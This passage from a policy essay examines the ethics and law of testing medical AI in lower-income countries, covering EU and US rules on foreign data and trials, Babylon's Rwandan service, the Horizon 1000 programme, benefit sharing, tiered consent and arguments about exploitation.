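The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. If it makes a consistent mistake, physicians should catch it in the first 100 cases, before anyone uses the medicine. A rarer mistake could get through. If the AI made a particular dangerous error once in 1,000 patients, there would be about a 90% chance of not seeing it in the first 100 patients and about a 60% chance of not seeing it in the first 500. The restriction to mild medicines therefore protects patients more than the early reviews do.

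The software in this test acts more independently than GPT-4o did at Penda, where a clinical officer made every decision and the model only commented. But it would be unfair to call Utah more reckless than Kenya on that basis alone, because acne is rarely dangerous, while Penda's patients included newborns with infections. Utah's patients can also see a doctor instead, although a visit may be expensive for someone without insurance.

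Utah is also a poor example of lax regulation because officials knew what they were permitting, set conditions, and can end the pilot. The girls in Salta and Facebook's users in Cambodia had no comparable oversight body. Countries are therefore best compared by who has the power to stop a test and how soon they would learn that it was going wrong. Kenya's data office, for example, learned of Worldcoin's scanning only after it had begun.

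### What would show that weak rules attract tests

Someone would first need a list of tests that covers commercial pilots as well as registered trials. For each test, the list would have to include the sponsor, the country, the dates, who approved it and what participants were told. Companies will not volunteer this information, but health ministries could require it for access to public clinics, and funders could require it in their grants.

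Changes in the law offer a natural experiment. In an invented example, a country starts to enforce a strict data law, and the number of foreign AI pilots there falls from 40 a year to 25, while the number in similar neighbouring countries that changed nothing falls from 38 to 36. The law probably accounts for about 13 of the 15 lost pilots, since two would have gone anyway. If the same companies started running more pilots in countries with weaker rules, that would be good evidence that they were avoiding the law. India's rules will make a real comparison like this possible if someone starts counting pilots before companies have to comply.

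Even that result would need careful interpretation, because strict rules also cost money to follow, and a small charity may cancel an ethical trial because it cannot afford the lawyers. It would help to compare the protocols that one company uses in different countries. If it asks for written consent in Toronto but relies on a general form in Lagos for the same software, with no scientific reason for the difference, it has given Nigerians less protection than Canadians, and its motive for choosing Lagos hardly matters.

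Ethics committees could provide the most direct evidence by publishing their refusals, with the protocol's title and sponsor. Anyone could then check whether a study rejected in London reappeared in Lusaka a few months later. Committees usually keep refusals confidential, partly to protect researchers' ideas, but they could publish them after a year.

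## Do the laws of rich countries follow their developers abroad?

A developer that collects data or tests a product abroad may still be bound by its home country's law, but van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that in health AI it mostly is not. They say the EU laws that restrict health data inside Europe, namely the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, do not govern how a developer gathers it in Accra or Nairobi.

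Van Kolfschooten and colleagues are right that Europe has no rule for AI data like the one it has for medicines, but they understate how far the GDPR and the AI Act already apply outside Europe.

### The rule for medicines

A 2001 directive set ethical requirements for drug trials inside the EU and left standards elsewhere to international talks. Three years later, Regulation 726/2004 extended the requirements to some trials abroad. A company that applies to sell a drug throughout the EU must state that its trials outside the Union met the directive's ethical requirements. Under the preamble, assessors should verify this, but the requirements need only be "equivalent", so trials abroad need not copy European paperwork. A 2014 regulation has since replaced the directive and keeps the idea of equivalence.

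The European Medicines Agency (2013), which assesses the applications, checks that the report of each main trial confirms review by an ethics committee, describes how patients consented and includes a sample consent form. It can also request inspections. Its figures for the main trials in applications from 2005 to 2011 leave out five very large trials:

| Region | Patients | Share of patients | Trial sites | Inspections requested, 2005–2011 |
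|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 342,179 | 38.1% | 25,420 | 122 |
| North America | 305,762 | 34.1% | 29,807 | 70 |
| Rest of the world | 249,950 | 27.8% | 15,064 | 89 |

The 27.8% is a share of patients, not of trials as van Kolfschooten and colleagues state. The figure also overstates the role of poorer countries, since nearly a fifth of those patients were in places such as Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Africa supplied 23,165 patients at 1,024 sites, and about four in five of them were in South Africa.

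The rule did not stop companies from running trials elsewhere, and it was not meant to. The share of patients from the rest of the world rose from 20% in the 2005 applications to 37% in the 2011 applications. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little data on whether the rule made trials more ethical, but they think it reasonable to assume that participants gained some protection.

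The inspection figures suggest that the protection was thin. The agency requested about one inspection for every 250 sites, and only 12 in Africa from 1997 to 2011. The rest of the world got proportionally more inspections than Europe or North America, but for most sites the agency relied on documents, which can be false. The letter recording ethics approval for Pfizer's trial in Kano was false, yet it would probably have passed a check of the file.

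People can also disagree about what counts as ethical under the rule. AstraZeneca's placebo trials of Seroquel took place mostly in LMICs, and van Kolfschooten and colleagues say the drug was approved in 2007, after the rule took effect.

The European Parliament approved a wider reform of medicines law in November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules* (2026). The Commission's original 2023 draft kept the statement about foreign trials.

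### Territorial extension

The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this kind of rule territorial extension. It applies only when something links the product to the EU, such as a company's application to sell a drug there. Regulators must then look at what happened abroad to decide whether the company has complied. A company that never sells the drug in the EU can ignore the rule.

An extraterritorial law applies to conduct abroad, regardless of where the product ends up. An EU law would be extraterritorial if it fined European companies for any trial without consent, even of a drug sold only in Nigeria. Under what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, companies adopt European rules worldwide without being legally required to, because running one system is cheaper than running several. Microsoft did this in 2018, when it offered the main GDPR rights to its consumers everywhere.

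An extraterritorial European law could protect a Ghanaian patient whatever a company did with her data, but Europe would struggle to enforce it in Ghana. Territorial extension is easier to enforce, because the regulator can refuse the product, but it protects her only if the company wants to sell in Europe. The Brussels effect, in which companies choose to follow European rules elsewhere, protects her only as long as it suits the company.

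### Does the GDPR protect people outside Europe?

The GDPR applies to a developer based in the EU when it trains a model on foreign health data. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues conclude otherwise because they misread the regulation as covering people outside the EU only if a company specifically targets them. Article 3 has two separate tests, and the targeting test is for companies with no establishment in the EU. That test covers people who are in the Union, so it would not help a patient in Ghana.

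For a European developer, the relevant test is Article 3(1) of the GDPR, which covers any processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), which represent the shared view of Europe's privacy regulators, state that the location and nationality of the people concerned do not matter. The GDPR therefore applies to a French company whose car-sharing app serves only Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. It also applies to a Finnish institute that studies only Sami people in Russia and hires a Canadian firm to handle the data.

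A developer in Munich that collects X-rays in Accra needs a legal basis for using health data, just as it would in Hamburg. It must also tell the patients what it is doing, with some exceptions for research. If it hires a Ghanaian firm to collect the X-rays, it must bind that firm by contract.

A Californian company with no presence in Europe has no GDPR duties when it collects Kenyan data. If it hires a Spanish firm to clean the data, the Spanish firm must secure the data and keep records, but the GDPR still does not require the Californian company to ask for consent. The European Data Protection Board says that Europe must not become a "data haven" for processing that raises "inadmissible ethical issues", but adds that this puts no further duties on the foreign client.

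The answer is less clear if the Californian company has a sales office in Berlin. The GDPR can apply when a company's processing abroad is "inextricably linked" to the work of its European office. The board's example is a Chinese online shop with a marketing office in Berlin, where the processing is linked to the shop's sales in Europe. A regulator could argue that training data from Kenya is linked to the sale of the finished model in Berlin, but that would stretch the example a good deal.

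Even when a rich country's law applies abroad, it doesn't guarantee protection. The German subsidiary behind Worldcoin's scanner was subject to the GDPR, but the order to delete Kenyans' iris data came from a Kenyan court. People who don't know that a European company holds their data are unlikely to complain to a regulator in Bavaria.

### What the AI Act asks about data

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that the AI Act's data rules for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, cover the quality of the data but not how a developer obtained it. They add that the Act does not require developers to disclose where the data came from. They base this on Article 10(3), which requires data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

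Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text from July 2026, weakens their claim. It requires developers to have suitable practices for managing their data, covering "data collection processes and the origin of data" and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires the developer's technical file to describe where the training data came from and how the developer obtained and selected it.

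The Act covers the origin of data but does little about ethics. The data practices it requires have to be "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system, which suggests that they are mainly meant to make it work well. A developer could record that it bought 100,000 scans from a hospital that never asked its patients, and Article 10 does not clearly require an assessor to refuse the product for that reason. The technical file goes to assessors and regulators, so the patients would not see it. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues are wrong about what the Act requires but largely right about the protection it gives people abroad.

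These duties may also never apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. It also gave developers a wider legal basis for using personal data to look for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

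According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the European Commission separately proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's annex. The high-risk requirements would no longer apply there, though the Commission could add some back later. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that only a few provisions of the Act would still cover devices.

Health Action International, a campaign group, objected to a similar plan in Parliament because devices would keep the high-risk label without any meaningful duties (*Medical AI at Risk*, 2026). Manufacturers mainly complain that they must follow two sets of rules for one product. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, reports that member states, which preferred to keep both sets, prevailed in the Omnibus talks, and that the industry is now looking to the revision of the device law. Parliament's health committee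 has approved that revision and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

If the move goes ahead, it will end medical AI developers' duty to document the origin of their data before that duty has applied to any device. The device law has its own requirements for technical files, but they focus on safety and performance.

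### Rules for tests on people

The Medical Devices Regulation comes closest to the rule for medicines. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues write that clinical investigations of devices must follow the Declaration of Helsinki, but the regulation's wording is a little looser. Its annex on investigations requires them to follow "recognised ethical principles", and the preamble refers to the Declaration.

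The bigger limit is that the requirement covers only clinical investigations, which are studies of a device on people. Many AI devices reach the market without one, because the manufacturer can rely on existing studies or on tests with stored images. Data from health apps and hospital archives also falls outside the requirement. A company that tests its tool on 500 patients in Accra and uses the results in Europe has to show that it treated the patients ethically, but the device law does not require it to show how it obtained half a million Ghanaians' records to train the tool.

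For tests inside the EU, the AI Act has much more detailed rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a developer that wants to try a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it must:

- submit a plan to the national regulator and get its approval, which in some countries is automatic if the regulator does not answer within 30 days;
- register the test, in most cases;
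- have an office or a legal representative in the EU;
- finish within six months, or twelve if it notifies the regulator of an extension.

Any ethics review that national law requires still applies, and Article 61 requires informed consent. The Omnibus extended Article 60 to products such as medical devices, though those products' own testing rules remain in force. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests of products in the part of the annex to which medical devices may soon move.

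These rules don't apply to a test in Argentina or Kenya, because the developer submits its plan to the regulator of the member state where the test takes place. But they make it easier to judge tests abroad. Critics of Salta's pregnancy predictions had to compare them with good practice in Pennsylvania. If a European company now tried similar software on poor families in a lower-income country, critics could point to a written standard that the company would have had to meet at home, provided the software counted as high-risk in Europe.

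The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule for devices that resembles Europe's rule for medicines. Since February 2019, a company that relies on a clinical investigation run abroad has had to state that the investigation followed good clinical practice, an international standard for trials that includes approval by an independent ethics committee and freely given informed consent. The company must also have supporting information available, such as how it obtained consent and what incentives it offered. The FDA must be able to inspect the site if it needs to.

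The rule lets a company that departed from the standard explain why and describe how it protected participants. It also gives less guidance than the Declaration of Helsinki on what a control arm should receive. The FDA dropped the Declaration from its equivalent rule for drugs in 2008. A sponsor that gave the control arm poor care might therefore find the FDA easier to satisfy than a strict reader of the Declaration.

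The trial at Penda's clinics, which had written consent and a safety board, would probably meet the rule's requirements. The rollout study might not, because patients had agreed to the use of their data but not to the tool. The question has not come up, because neither study was part of an application to sell AI Consult in the United States.

Like the European device law, the FDA's rule covers studies that support an application, so it usually doesn't cover training data. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked developers of AI devices to describe where their training and test data came from. Its concern was whether the devices would work for American patients.

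### One X-ray model, two sets of records

A hypothetical company in Munich wants to sell software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It needs 100,000 stored scans with the radiologists' reports, and can get them from a group of German hospitals or from a hospital in Accra.

| | German records | Ghanaian records |
|---|---|---|
| Law that binds the hospital | GDPR and German health law | Ghana's Data Protection Act, 2012 |
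| GDPR duties of the company | Yes, if the scans are personal data | Yes, if the scans are personal data |
| AI Act, from August 2028 | Company must document the origin of the scans | The same, but the scans may not represent European patients |
| Medical Devices Regulation | No ethical requirement for stored scans | No ethical requirement for stored scans |
| FDA, if the company also sells in the US | Asks where the data came from; conditions on consent only for clinical investigations | The same |

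The company's duties are almost identical in both cases, but the hospitals' duties differ. A German hospital needs a legal basis before it passes on health records, which often means the patients' consent or a specific permission for research. The hospital in Accra is outside the authority of European regulators and has to follow Ghanaian law, which also restricts the use of health data without consent but allows exceptions.

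This matters most if the hospital replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the key. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. The Munich company could therefore argue that the GDPR does not apply to its copy of the scans. A German hospital would still have had to follow the GDPR before sharing its records, but possibly no one who handled the Ghanaian records had to.

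The result would change if the company ran the collection itself, for example by paying the hospital to scan new patients to its specification. The company would then be deciding why and how to collect the data, and the GDPR would apply from the first scan. European law is therefore stricter with a developer that works closely with a hospital abroad than with one that buys a finished data set and asks few questions. That is a bad incentive, because the developer working with the hospital is better placed to make sure patients understand what is happening.

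The German standard is also changing. Under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 law, developers will be able to apply from 2029 for permission to use many kinds of health records inside a secure computer system. Patients will be able to opt out, but nobody will have to ask them first. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes a shift towards keeping European data in place, and warns that moving it out of the EU to build global data sets is now a legal liability. It will therefore soon be too simple to compare Germany and Ghana only on whether patients must consent. A fair comparison would ask whether Ghanaians have anything equivalent to the protections Germans will have: an authority that decides who may use their records, a right to opt out, and a secure system that the records do not leave.

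If the company were in Boston and had no European office, the GDPR would not cover the Ghanaian records. The AI Act would apply only if the company sold the software in Europe, and in the United States the FDA would mostly look at how well it worked on Americans. A European company that built the software only for Ghana could also avoid the AI Act, which regulates what companies sell or use in the EU, but it would still have to follow the GDPR.

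### Should access to the market depend on how developers collect data?

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose extending the medicines rule to AI. A developer could sell a system in Europe only if it had collected the data ethically throughout the project, in every country where it worked. The rule would apply to companies in Boston as well as Munich. It would also reward careful collectors, who now compete with companies that spend less on consent.

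The AI Act will require developers to record where their data came from, at least for systems that stay under its high-risk rules. There is still no standard for judging those records, and no one has the power to refuse a product based on them.

Checking would be harder than for drugs, though. The medicines agency's figures cover more than 1,340 trials in 677 applications, or about two per application, and each trial has a list of sites. An AI developer may combine dozens of data sets, some public and years old, and may start from a model that another company trained. In Europe, private certification firms rather than one agency assess most medical devices. Without a clear rule for old data whose origin nobody can trace, developers would either abandon it or guess on the forms.

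The main objection in principle is that European lawmakers would unilaterally set conditions for hospitals and patients in countries that had no vote on them. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues raise this themselves, and warn that exporting "Western-style" norms could make the problem worse. The EU's highest court has allowed rules of this kind. It let the EU charge airlines for the emissions of whole flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside EU airspace. It also held that EU welfare rules cover cattle transported from Germany to Uzbekistan even after the lorry has left the Union.

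The EU won in court, but the dispute over airlines continued. China told its carriers not to take part, the United States passed a law that let its government forbid American airlines to comply, and the EU suspended the charge for long-distance flights. The medicines rule has caused far less trouble. One likely reason is that most host countries already have the same requirements, such as approval by an ethics committee. Scott defends territorial extension on the grounds that Europeans are only taking responsibility for harm they may cause abroad. This argument is more convincing for the Munich company than for the Boston one, though European hospitals would be using the Boston company's product too.

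One way to meet the objection would be for the EU to refuse products whose developers broke the law of the country where they collected the data. The EU's deforestation regulation already combines such a test with a European standard, requiring importers of products such as cocoa to show that farmers obeyed local law and cleared no forest. If AI products had to pass a test of local law, a Kenyan judgment like the one against Worldcoin could have consequences in Europe, and Kenyans would have set the standard. The test would not help where local law is weak, so the EU would still need a minimum of its own, such as independent ethics review.

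A condition on sales could also harm the people it is meant to protect. A developer that finds Ghanaian records too hard to certify may use only European ones, and its tool may then work badly in Ghana. The EU could reduce that risk by accepting local ethics approvals and helping to pay for the committees that issue them.

The rule would not cover tests of products that never reach Europe. For those, van Kolfschooten and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to EU research grants through guidelines and codes of conduct. They also discuss an international agreement on sharing benefits, which would answer the objection that the rule is unilateral, but they expect it to be difficult to negotiate. The revision of the device law would be an obvious place to add a condition on data, but so far lawmakers have mostly looked for requirements to remove.

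## What do host communities keep when the test is over?

Even if the EU refused every AI product built on badly collected data, a clinic in Rwanda could still lose a tool its staff relied on. Medical research has a rule for this called post-trial access. Under the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors and researchers must arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep getting a treatment that proves beneficial and reasonably safe, if they still need it. The sponsor, the health system or the government may provide it, and an ethics committee must approve any exception. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences also ask sponsors to make a successful product available to the host community.

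### Why software is harder to keep than a drug

The Declaration's rule suits someone with HIV whose pills would otherwise run out when the trial ended. It fits a tool like AI Consult badly, and the wider duty to the community fits better. A patient who came to Penda once with a cough doesn't need the software again, but the clinic may use it every day. The rule also covers only treatments that worked, and the Nairobi trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failures.

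A clinic that uses a model like GPT-4o sends every question over the internet to the owner's computers, and the owner can raise the price, change the model or switch it off. A clinic has more security with a drug, because it can keep the pills it buys and other firms can make the same drug once the patent expires. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would shut down a group of older models, which may be too short for a health ministry that needs a year to run a trial. Price is probably the smaller worry, since the cost of using a model of a given quality has fallen quickly. But a clinic that got the tool free during a pilot may have no budget for even a low price.

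Changing the model matters because a trial's result holds only for the version tested. In a hypothetical example, the old model finds 60 real problems in 1,000 visits, and clinicians act on 80% of its warnings about them, so they fix 48. The new model finds 80 real problems but raises many more false alarms. Clinicians get tired of the alerts and act on only half of the warnings about real problems, so they fix 40 and patients get worse care.

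A clinic could catch some of this by keeping a few hundred old cases that doctors have already judged and testing each new version on them first. It could also download a model and run it itself, so that nobody could withdraw it, but it would then need its own computers and engineers.

### Babyl in Rwanda

Rwanda has already lost a national digital health service, Babyl, which the British company Babylon Health set up in 2016. A patient dialled a short code on any mobile phone, and a nurse or doctor called back, gave advice and sent a prescription code by text message. Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) describes a ten-year agreement, made in March 2020, that opened the service to members of the public insurance schemes and promised AI to help sort patients by urgency. Musange Furere, Absolomon and colleagues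 (2026), in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, report that Babyl reached 450 of the country's 510 primary care facilities. More than 80% of its clients had community-based health insurance, the low-cost scheme that covers most Rwandans.

A Babylon executive said at the signing that Rwanda was the company's first choice partly because its regulations and infrastructure favoured technology businesses. Companies rarely say publicly that a country's rules attracted them, though she was talking about rules for investors, not protections for patients. Babyl's managing director praised Rwanda for "acting as a proof of concept country".

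People provided most of the care by phone. Babylon (2020) describes an AI tool for sorting patients at health centres. Patients could decline to use it, and the Gates Foundation supported it with its second grant to Babylon.

The service was good, at least for common illnesses. For *The Medium Matters* (2025), Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues trained people to pose as patients with malaria or a cold. These people made 2,532 visits, some by phone through Babyl and some in person at clinics. Providers handled malaria about equally well by phone and in person. For colds, Babyl's staff were almost 30 percentage points more likely to give correct care, which meant ordering no unnecessary tests or medicines. Babyl's consultations were about 30% shorter, and patients paid less for them.

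Babylon lost $221 million in 2022. On 7 August 2023 it told staff that it would wind Babyl down while looking for a buyer, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*, and two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy that week. By then Babyl had about 2.8 million registered users, roughly a fifth of Rwanda's population, though other counts are nearer 2.5 million. The health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met Babyl's managing director to draw up a contingency plan. Two weeks later the managing director was still saying that operations continued without interruption, The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) reports. The agreement had more than six years left to run, but a former employee told the Rwandan press that the service stopped around 7 September, according to allAfrica. The ministry advised patients to go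 to their nearest health facility.

British patients fared better. Another company, eMed, bought Babylon's British business, including its general practice, so those patients kept their doctors.

The debts of Babylon, the parent company, are enough to explain why the money stopped. Musange Furere and colleagues attribute the closure to several problems, including dependence on donors and poor links with clinics, but they finished their interviews in January 2023, months before Babylon collapsed. Poor links with clinics may better explain why it was hard for anyone else to keep the service going. Clinic staff could not see Babyl's consultation records, so the service ran separately from the public system.

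What happened next is unclear. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues write that Irembo, a Rwandan company that runs the government's online services, took over Babyl's operations in 2023, and that Babyl's share of outpatient consultations had risen to 25% by 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the service halting in September 2023, and the two papers share two authors. Irembo may have taken over the systems without running the service.

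Under the 2020 agreement, Babyl was to compile electronic medical records for much of the population. Researchers have since analysed de-identified data on about 3.9 million consultations, so at least one copy survives. But nobody appears to have said publicly who now holds the records that include patients' names. There is no sign that anyone sold them. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law treats health data as sensitive, but it gave organisations until October 2023 to comply, a month after Babyl stopped operating.

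Patients of other health start-ups face the same uncertainty. CIPESA's *Patient Data Privacy in the Age of Telemedicine* (2023) found that some companies' privacy policies do not cover mergers or takeovers. Users of the Ghanaian company mPharma agree in advance that a buyer may receive their data. The company promises to notify them, but its policy does not mention a right to refuse.

The government turned to e-Ubuzima, a records system that Rwandans built. TechCabal's *Rwanda hopes to ditch paper health records by December with e-Ubuzima rollout* (2025) reports that the ministry wanted it in every public facility by the end of 2025. Rwanda also kept the skills of several hundred people who had worked for Babyl. But some of the experience left the country. On Telemedicine ABC's sales page, *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, former Babyl staff, including an engineer based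 in London, offer to adapt the model for other places.

### Horizon 1000

The Gates Foundation returned to Rwanda in January 2026 with a larger partner, OpenAI. The two organisations are committing $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support" to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028 (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). OpenAI calls the programme a pilot, and its tools are meant to help staff follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Rwanda has about 500 health centres, so even if all of them joined, the programme would need about 500 more clinics from other countries or from Rwanda's smaller health posts.

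The sum comes to $50,000 per clinic, but OpenAI did not say how much of that is cash and how much is software. It also did not say which models the clinics would use, who would own the patient data and the tools, whether OpenAI could train on the data, or who would pay after 2028. The partners may have settled these points in unpublished agreements.

It is hard to tell from public sources how many clinics had a working tool by late 2026. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) listed Horizon 1000 first among the Gates Foundation's projects that July, but a list of funded projects doesn't show whether clinics were using the tool.

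Rwanda's government supports the partnership. After President Paul Kagame met Bill Gates in July 2026, Kagame's office said they had discussed "accelerating collaboration" in health and AI, according to allAfrica's *Kagame, Gates Discuss Cooperation in Health, AI, Agriculture* (2026). Two days later, Gates argued to an audience that included Nsanzimana, who had handled the Babyl crisis, that Africa should get AI from the early stages of its development, because waiting until rich countries had benefited would widen the health gap (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)).

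Gates has a point, given how few trials of medical AI have taken place in Africa. But the best time to settle the terms is also early on, because a ministry loses most of its bargaining power once its clinics depend on a tool.

The programme's critics mostly worry about this dependence. Diphoko (2026), in *Navigating the risks of AI in healthcare*, warns African governments to be careful about accepting free AI tools and fears that handing over health data will hold back local companies. His main example is a $2.5 billion health partnership between Kenya and the United States, which a Kenyan court suspended over the sharing of health data. That deal was between governments, so it shows what can go wrong with data but doesn't show that Horizon 1000 has the same fault. Shortly before Horizon 1000 launched, ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, drew a lesson from Babyl: "Evidence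 of impact doesn't guarantee sustainability."

Rwanda is better placed than it was in 2020 because it now has its own records system, e-Ubuzima. If the new tools work through that system and the ministry controls access, Rwanda can keep the records even if the tools are withdrawn. The Gates Foundation has also promised more money and will spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). However, the foundation's chief executive does not think AI can make up for governments' cuts to global health.

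### Benefit sharing and the Nagoya Protocol

Post-trial access covers the product that a community helped to test. Benefit sharing is wider and covers what a community should get when its resources help to make a product sold elsewhere. The main legal model is the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, an agreement about plants, animals and microbes under the Convention on Biological Diversity. A company that wants to study a plant for a new drug needs the prior informed consent of the country that provides it, and of indigenous or local communities where they have rights over it. The company and the providers then agree on terms, including what the company will give in return, such as royalties, training or joint research. Countries where companies use such material must also check that the companies obtained it legally.

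The protocol does not cover human genetic material or medical records, so for AI it is only a model. Even for plants, communities may receive little. The San people of southern Africa chewed the hoodia plant to suppress hunger, and a South African research council patented the active ingredient without asking them. In 2003 the San won an agreement for 8% of the milestone payments and 6% of the royalties, but they received very little because the companies involved later abandoned the product. A share of future sales can be worth nothing, so communities have good reason to ask for some benefit at the start.

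Consent and agreed terms would be easy enough to apply to AI. A hospital in Accra could refuse to share its X-rays until a developer had agreed what it would give in return. Foreign companies already give African governments free technology in exchange for access to citizens' data, according to van Kolfschooten and colleagues, but the citizens have no part in these deals.

Working out a fair return is harder. Suppose 50 hospitals each supply 20,000 scans to train a program that is 92% accurate, and retraining it without any one hospital's scans lowers accuracy to 91.9%. By that measure, each hospital contributed almost nothing, and the 50 losses add up to only five percentage points, even though there would be no program without the hospitals. Game theorists have a fairer method, which averages what a hospital adds to every possible combination of the others, but 50 hospitals have more than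 a quadrillion combinations, so developers can only estimate the result. Paying a fixed amount per record is cruder, but anyone can check it.

Copying also makes scans hard to control. A country that lets a company take leaves from a forest can refuse the next visit, but a developer with a copy of 20,000 scans never needs to come back and can pass the copy on. The hospital therefore has to bargain before it sends the first file. It still keeps its scans after sharing them, so it can offer them to a Ghanaian university for free and charge the company in Munich.

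Members of the biodiversity convention faced the same difficulty when companies began to download gene sequences instead of collecting plants. In 2024 they agreed on a fund that does not require tracing individual contributions. Large companies that profit from sequence data should pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, and at least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. A similar fund for health data could pay for clinics in the countries that supplied it. But payments into the biodiversity fund are voluntary, and companies were slow to start paying.

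### Tiered consent

The African Academy of Sciences, a body of scientists based in Nairobi, has proposed tiered consent for health research. Instead of signing once for every later use, as Penda's patients did, participants choose which uses they accept. A form might ask separately about:

- the present study only;
- later studies of the same disease;
- any health research;
- sharing with researchers abroad;
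- use by companies.

The hospital attaches each patient's consent answers to their record. If 9,000 of 10,000 patients agree to the study but only 2,500 agree to let companies use their records, a developer gets 2,500 records. This works as long as everyone who receives the records respects the answers and passes them on.

Withdrawing consent is harder once a model has been trained on a patient's record. As with the Kenyans' iris scans, deleting the record does not undo the training already done on it, and no developer is likely to retrain a model for one patient. An honest consent form would therefore warn people that they can withdraw fully only before training begins. It could also promise to leave the records of anyone who withdraws out of the next version, since developers often replace their models.

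Tiered consent also takes time in a crowded clinic, and patients may not understand five questions any better than one. It brings patients no return, since those who agree to commercial use get no more than those who refuse. It would work best alongside benefit sharing, with the hospital or ministry negotiating the terms and each patient deciding whether to be included.

### What counts as a benefit where infrastructure is missing?

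A free licence for diagnostic software is of little use to a clinic with no reliable electricity, and finding a disease helps a patient only if someone can treat it. Babyl faced similar problems in Rwanda, where its doctors prescribed medicines that health centres had run out of. Five of the 12 centres that Musange Furere and colleagues studied had no Babyl agent to help patients use the service, and every participant over 50 needed help to register. The researchers chose participants to represent different kinds of user, so these figures do not describe all Rwandans, but they suggest that the service worked best for people who were already better off.

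A developer could instead leave the clinic with something it would keep after the test, such as a records system, a repaired X-ray machine or a trained engineer. These are less impressive than an AI model, and equipment fails if nobody pays for repairs. The host community should have a say in the choice. When researchers asked how to improve Babyl, Rwandans suggested having an agent at every health centre, improving rural phone coverage, keeping medicines in stock, and providing care for chronic diseases such as diabetes.

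## Can a test be wrong if the participants agree and gain from it?

A company that leaves a clinic with no lasting benefit can still defend its test by arguing that the clinic was no worse off than before, its patients gained something while the test ran, and everyone agreed to take part. This kind of defence is harder to answer than it looks, and philosophers have debated it for decades, mostly in relation to sweatshops and drug trials.

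### The non-worseness claim

The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the defence its usual name, the non-worseness claim. Applied to a trial in a poor country, it goes like this:

1. The sponsor is free not to run the trial. Nobody blames a company in Boston for never testing anything in Nairobi.
2. Compared with no trial, the trial leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.
3. Everyone who takes part consents.
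4. So running the trial cannot be morally worse than not running it.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain why a company that helps people a little deserves more blame than one that ignores them. Erik Malmqvist describes this puzzle in *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*. Under the accepted rules, sponsors need not run trials in developing countries, even when participants would benefit considerably. But sponsors who do run them must not exploit people, even those who would agree to it and gain from it. Defenders of the AZT trials made a similar point when they said that no Malawian woman missed out on the long course because she joined.

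In a hypothetical case, an American company wants to test software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It chooses a district hospital in a lower-income country, where a nurse currently checks patients' eyes.

| | Effect of the test, compared with no test |
|---|---|
| Company | Gains $1 million from faster and cheaper evidence, before paying the hospital |
| Hospital | Receives $100,000 and spends $40,000 on staff time |
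| 2,000 patients | 30 learn of a disease the nurse would have missed; 4 get a false all-clear for a disease she would have found |

The company ends up $900,000 ahead and the hospital $60,000 ahead. Nobody knows in advance who the four unlucky patients will be, and each patient is more likely to gain than to lose.

Wertheimer did not think that the hospital's gain settles the matter. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and both sides can gain from it. The victim is worse off than she would be under a fair deal, even if she is better off than with no deal. If a fair payment here were $250,000, the hospital would be $60,000 better off than with no deal and $150,000 worse off than with a fair one.

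It is hard to say what makes a payment fair. An equal split of the gains seems fair, and would mean paying the hospital $520,000, but the party who gains less can still be taking advantage of the other. Suppose a man lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If he values his life at $1 million, he gets 99.9% of their combined gain, yet the seller is clearly taking advantage of him.

Wertheimer judges a deal by the price that well-informed people under no undue pressure would agree on in a competitive market. That standard rules out the $1,000 bottle but protects the hospital less. If 50 hospitals could host the test equally well, competition would push the payment down towards the $40,000 it costs them, and $100,000 would look generous. Anyone who uses the market standard has to decide first whether a hospital's poverty counts as undue pressure.

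### Is the sponsor really free to stay away?

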